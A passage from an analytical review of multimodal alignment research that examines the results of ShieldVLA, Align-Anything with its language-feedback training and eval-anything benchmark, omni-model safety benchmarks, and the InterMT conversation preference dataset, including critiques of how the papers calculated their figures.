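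Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue in *ShieldVLA* that penalizing average cost still allows some violations and can also make a robot too cautious where there is no danger. Their method trains a separate model to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. Training rewards only progress on the task if it can, and otherwise aims only at getting back to safety. The table compares this method with SafeVLA in five simulated environments, counting a run as successful only if it has no violations.

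| Environment | SafeVLA success | ShieldVLA success | SafeVLA cost | ShieldVLA cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

ShieldVLA did better in every environment, and its success rate was 13 points higher on average. Tayal and Nambi put the average fall in cost at 57%, but the figures in the table work out to 47% if each environment counts equally and 55% if the costs are added together. Cost fell by the smallest percentage on the two Safety-CHORES tasks, which come from SafeVLA's own benchmark.

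In another test, on TurtleBot-Nav, Tayal and Nambi isolated the effect of the λ penalty by keeping their safety estimator but going back to a penalty weighted by a moving λ. Cost was 7.80, close to ShieldVLA's 6.90 and far below SafeVLA's 14.6, but success dropped from 54% to 33%. Most of the safety gain on this task seems to have come from a better estimate of danger, while dropping the penalty in safe situations mainly helped the robot finish its task.

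## Align-Anything: written feedback for text, images, audio and video

Align-Anything is the broadest of the group's projects and the source of Safe RLHF-V's extra instruction data. It includes training software, a dataset of about 200,000 preferences, a training method called learning from language feedback, and a benchmark called eval-anything. The preferences record how well an answer follows the user's instructions. They do not record harm, which SafeSora and Safe RLHF-V cover with a separate safety judgment.

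### What the software supports

The software runs the same training loop on many kinds of model, and users supply the model and the data. According to Align-Anything's documentation, ordinary fine-tuning needs questions with answers, while reward models and DPO need a chosen and a rejected answer to each question. PPO needs only prompts.

Align-Anything's *Overview* lists fine-tuning, reward models, DPO and PPO as working for three tasks: answering text with text, answering text and images with text, and answering text and images with text and images. For generating images, video or audio from text, only fine-tuning and DPO have a check mark. Reward models and PPO have a tools symbol, which presumably means they are unfinished. The list includes no cost model or safety limit.

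In the *Align Anything* paper, Ji and colleagues nevertheless used PPO to train an image generator, Chameleon-7B. Chameleon produces an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces words, so PPO for text is easy to apply to it. The unfinished entries probably refer to diffusion models.

### What the preferences measure

Ji and colleagues took prompts from 24 existing datasets, rewrote them with the help of models such as GPT-4o, and collected answers from 27 models. Annotators scored each answer from 0 to 3 on several aspects of quality and gave their reasons. Three aspects apply to every modality:

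- **Prompt adherence:** whether the answer contains what the prompt asked for.
- **Rule conformity:** whether it respects logic, physics and any other rules that apply to the scene.
- **Information richness:** whether it is thorough and detailed.

The remaining aspects depended on the type of output. Annotators judged whether text was clear and whether sound flowed without abrupt changes. For video, they looked at the transitions between frames, whether the story was coherent and whether movement looked natural. If an answer mixed text and images, the two had to match.

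Some of the text prompts come from PKU-SafeRLHF, the group's safety dataset for text, so the data may include harmful requests. The methamphetamine instructions in the BeaverTails example would score higher than the refusal on prompt adherence and information richness.

AI models also helped label the data, with GPT-4o working on text and images and Gemini 1.5 Pro on video and audio. Ji and colleagues found that these models agreed less with people on tasks that went beyond text.

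### Why the group asked for written feedback

People also agreed less with one another. For each of eight tasks, ten annotators compared 100 pairs of answers. The table shows how often they agreed, with and without written feedback.

| Input | Output | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Text and image | Text | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Text | Image | 63.2% | 69.2% |
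| Text and image | Text and image | 62.7% | 68.3% |
| Text and video | Text | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Text | Video | 60.8% | 65.8% |
| Text and audio | Text | 61.8% | 68.6% |
| Text | Audio | 58.7% | 64.3% |

Without feedback, agreement is at least 10 points lower on every task that involves more than text. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the many qualities, such as style and correctness, that a single preference has to reflect, with each new modality adding more. The group solved a version of this problem in Safe RLHF by asking about helpfulness and harm separately. In Align-Anything, it kept one overall preference but also asked for a critique of the answer's strengths and weaknesses, with suggestions for improvement.

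The feedback raised agreement by 0.9 points for text and by about 6 points on average for the other tasks, though agreement on all of those tasks remained lower than for text. It is unclear how much of the gain reflects better choices, because Ji and colleagues do not say whether the ten annotators each wrote their own feedback or all read the same critique. A shared critique could push everyone towards the same choice without improving it.

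### Learning from language feedback

The training method uses the written feedback to create new preference pairs:

1. **Train a critic.** Fine-tune the starting model to predict the dataset's feedback from a prompt and an answer, by minimizing −log P(feedback | prompt, answer).
2. **Sample an answer.** Give the starting model a prompt.
3. **Criticize it.** Have the critic write feedback on that answer.
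4. **Revise it.** Add the suggestions to the prompt and have the starting model answer again.
5. **Train on the pair.** Label the revised answer as preferred and the first one as rejected, then use such pairs for DPO, or to train a reward model for PPO.

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a red bicycle outside a bakery and asks for a two-sentence description. The model writes four sentences and mentions a dog that isn't there. The critic approves of the description of the bicycle and bakery, points out the dog and the length as errors, and suggests removing the dog and cutting the description to two sentences. The revised answer includes both changes.

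DPO then trains the model to make the revised answer more likely relative to the first, given the original request without the suggestions. Ji and colleagues set β to 0.1. If training doubles the probability of the revised answer and halves that of the first, the difference inside the DPO loss is 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2) = 0.14, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. With enough pairs like this one, the model should learn to avoid invented details and respect length limits without a critic.

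The idea comes from Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. Ji and colleagues tested whether the critic needs to be trained. On image-and-text questions, revised answers had a win rate of 57.8% against first answers when the trained critic gave the feedback, and 44.8% when the starting model criticized itself. On the other four tasks, the win rates were 56.9% to 67.2% with the trained critic and 33.4% to 47.5% without it. According to the AI judges, untrained self-criticism made answers worse on all five tasks.

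The method labels the revised answer in each pair as better without checking. If revisions on the training prompts were about as good as those in the same test, and ties were rare, roughly 42% of the image-and-text pairs were labelled the wrong way round. Training can still work because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones, but having a person or a second model check them might well improve it.

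### Results and the "5.83 times" claim

Ji and colleagues compared this method with training on the dataset's ordinary preference labels, using the same number of pairs. The table shows each model's change from its starting score. The tests use different scales, so gains are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Model | Start | DPO, labels | DPO, feedback | PPO, labels | PPO, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
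| LLaVA-Bench (image questions) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.03 | −1.83 | +7.33 | +2.64 | +8.73 |
| LLaVA-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 90.46 | +7.90 | +9.87 | +5.17 | +10.13 |
| MIA-Bench (layered instructions) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.15 | +3.15 | +4.17 | +9.79 | +11.44 |
| MIA-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.34 | +0.38 | +5.09 | +6.23 | +9.92 |
| ImageReward (generated images) | Chameleon-7B | −0.80 | +0.15 | +0.34 | +0.28 | +0.36 |
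| HPS v2 (generated images) | Chameleon-7B | 25.19 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.37 | +0.52 |
| InterleavedBench (mixed text and images) | Chameleon-7B | 1.63 | +0.02 | +0.07 | −0.28 | +0.15 |
| Video-ChatGPT (video questions) | Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.01 | +0.02 | +0.28 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| AIR-Bench (audio questions) | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 6.61 | +0.03 | +0.10 | −0.12 | +0.02 |

Written feedback beat ordinary labels in all 18 comparisons. Ordinary labels left a model worse than it started three times, which never happened with written feedback. This is good evidence for the method, although some of the differences are tiny.

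Ji and colleagues report that the average improvement in the table is 5.83 times that of ordinary training. They don't define this figure, even in the appendix, and the obvious calculations don't reproduce it. Dividing each improvement by that of ordinary training gives a meaningful ratio only in the 15 comparisons where ordinary training helped. Those ratios average 5.03 for DPO, 2.10 for PPO and 3.66 overall.

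An average of ratios is a poor summary here because a ratio becomes huge when the gain from ordinary labels is close to zero. On video questions, DPO gained 0.28 points with feedback and 0.02 without, a ratio of 14. On LLaVA-Bench, the larger LLaVA model gained 9.87 points with feedback and 7.90 without, a ratio of only 1.25, though the difference of almost 2 points may be no less important. The median of the 15 ratios, about 2, better describes the typical result.

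It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the feedback itself. The new pairs consist of the model's own answers, whereas many of the dataset's answers came from other models. Training on a model's own answers may help regardless of who criticizes them. A good control would have been to sample two answers from the model and let a judge choose between them. The InterleavedBench row is some evidence that the feedback itself helps, because Chameleon-7B wrote all of the dataset's answers for that task and feedback still did better.

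Ji and colleagues also trained critics on less feedback, and the resulting pairs still worked better than ordinary preference labels, even with only a quarter as many critiques as labels. They conclude that a small amount of written feedback is more useful than many preference labels. They do not compare the annotation effort, and writing a critique takes much longer than choosing between two answers.

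The experiments do not cover video and audio generation, the two tasks on which annotators agreed least. These tasks were probably left out because the revision step needs a model that can use a written critique.

### The eval-anything benchmark

Eval-anything has one part for understanding and one for generation. The understanding part has 164 questions, each with a sound and an image or video. In one example, the picture shows a frightened person and the sound is a barking dog, so a model needs both to explain the fear. GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10, using reference answers and keywords from ten people.

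The generation part tests whether a model follows instructions in each modality, chooses suitable modalities, and makes the outputs fit together. The published scores follow this formula:

score = α × [½(T + V) · s(TV) + ½(T + A) · s(TA) + ½(V + A) · s(VA)]

T, V and A are the model's scores out of 10 for following instructions in text, images or video, and audio. Each s measures how well two outputs fit together, and α reflects how many of 25 people wanted the combination of modalities that the model chose. GPT-4o scored 9.51, 9.70 and 6.64 for following instructions, and its pairs of outputs scored 0.51, 0.56 and 0.67 for fit. With α = 0.266, its total is 0.266 × (4.90 + 4.52 + 5.47) = 3.96.

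GPT-4o came first on generation and Gemini 1.5 Pro came first overall, but these are 2024 models and the ranking is out of date. The language models only wrote prompts for separate image and sound generators, and the ranking changed with the choice of generator. When Ji and colleagues replaced the image generator with a video generator, GPT-4o's score fell to 2.33, behind both Gemini and the small text model Llama-3.1-8B.

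The judge that measures fit is another weak point, since it agreed with human annotators only 66.4% of the time. The published instructions for those annotators are also confusing. In one place, 5 is the score for contradictory outputs and 1 is the score for the best ones, but elsewhere 5 is the top score.

Safety is one of four categories of understanding questions in eval-anything. GPT-4 checks whether the model refused when people, judging by their personal values, would have refused. The overall score averages the four categories and then averages the result with the generation score, so safety counts for one-eighth. A model can make up for unsafe answers by being better at something else, which the safety limit in Safe RLHF-V is meant to prevent.

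### All-modality models and safety tests in 2026

Ji and colleagues knew of no open model that handled every modality, so they trained separate models for image, video and audio questions. Their experiments show that one method works on several kinds of model, but not whether a single model can learn from feedback on all modalities together.

Open models have since come closer. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) presents an open-weight model from the Korean company NAVER with text, audio and vision as both inputs and outputs. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes open models that process and generate language, images, video, audio and robot actions. However, audio goes only to the part of Cosmos 3 that generates outputs, while the part that reasons works from text, images and video.

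Most models with "omni" in their names do less. The *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* (2026), which describes software for running such models, lists eight in its main omni category. Six produce only text and audio, and the other two also produce images. No model on its full list can both take in and produce text, images, audio and video. The experiment that Ji and colleagues could not run is now possible for text, images and audio, but video is still a problem.

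Safety tests have grown along with the models. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) converts 972 harmful requests into 24 forms each, including speech, pictures, video and combinations of these. It counts a response only if the model can correctly describe the input, which avoids the problem, seen with VideoCrafter1, of counting failure as safety.

All 11 models gave harmful answers more often when a request combined text, sound and pictures or video than when it used only one modality. The rate rose from 17.63% to 60.17% for MiniCPM-o 2.6 and from 7.25% to 11.28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only three models scored above 0.6 on both safety and consistency across the 24 forms. Unified-IO 2 had the highest consistency score but the lowest safety score, so high consistency alone doesn't show that a model is safe. The safety score credits refusals but not helpfulness, so it can't distinguish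 a bare refusal from a useful explanation.

Pan and colleagues also tried to make such models safer with existing safety datasets. They found two for text and two for text with images, but none for audio or for video that a model watches. SafeSora's harm labels are for video that a model generates. Converting the existing data into other modalities did not easily solve the problem, because the same amount of training data became less effective as the combinations of modalities grew more complex. Align-Anything has preferences for audio and video inputs, but it lacks the harm labels needed to replace the missing safety datasets.

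*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested safety filters on about 184,000 samples. The filters had trouble detecting harmful intent spread across modalities. They also raised false alarms when the researchers replaced the input with a blank image or silence, or paired harmless media with wording typical of attacks. Like the text cost model that flagged a novelist's lockpick, the filters seem to have responded to surface features.

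*MCBench* (2026) notes that Omni-SafetyBench tests only whether models refuse openly harmful requests, and presents a benchmark for models that process vision, audio and speech together. *UniSAFE* (2026) tests models that generate content as well as understand it, and has harm categories for images and text.

### InterMT: preferences over whole conversations

The feedback in Align-Anything covers one answer at a time, but people often ask for a picture, look at it and then request changes. *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 32,459 human preferences over conversations that mix text and images. Yang's group built the conversations using language models that could call tools to generate, edit or find images, because models at the time could not handle such exchanges alone. The dataset has 52,600 conversations with an average of 5.33 images each, and about 42% have five or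 more turns.

Annotators judged nine aspects of helpfulness. Four apply to a single turn: whether the text and image match, how good the image looks, whether the turn fits the context, and how good the text is. Five apply to the whole conversation: awareness of context, completeness, recognition of the crucial steps, consistency between text and images, and a coherent style.

Chen and colleagues call this "decoupled helpfulness", although decoupling in Safe RLHF meant separating helpfulness from harm. InterMT uses the word for dividing helpfulness into parts, and none of the nine aspects is about harm. The team filtered out explicit content instead of labeling it.

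InterMT also tests how well AI annotators match human ones. They agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns, and markedly less on whole conversations. Chen and colleagues conclude that replacing human annotators "remains inadvisable" for now. Yet the labels in Safe RLHF-V, which the group had released two months earlier, probably came from GPT-4o.

Their benchmark results are worse still. When choosing the better of two responses, five models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, matched human choices between 50.3% and 54.9% of the time on average, hardly better than guessing. Chen and colleagues' claim that models judge single turns better than whole conversations holds when models give scores, but in the paired choices five of the ten set-ups did better on whole conversations. The models were much better at recognizing whether a conversation had completed the crucial steps of a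 task, scoring up to 4.38 out of 5.

The group's judge model, trained on the human preferences in InterMT, reached 75% consistency with people, better than most of the commercial models. Training on more of the early turns of a conversation improved its predictions about later turns, but the benefit shrank as the conversation went on.
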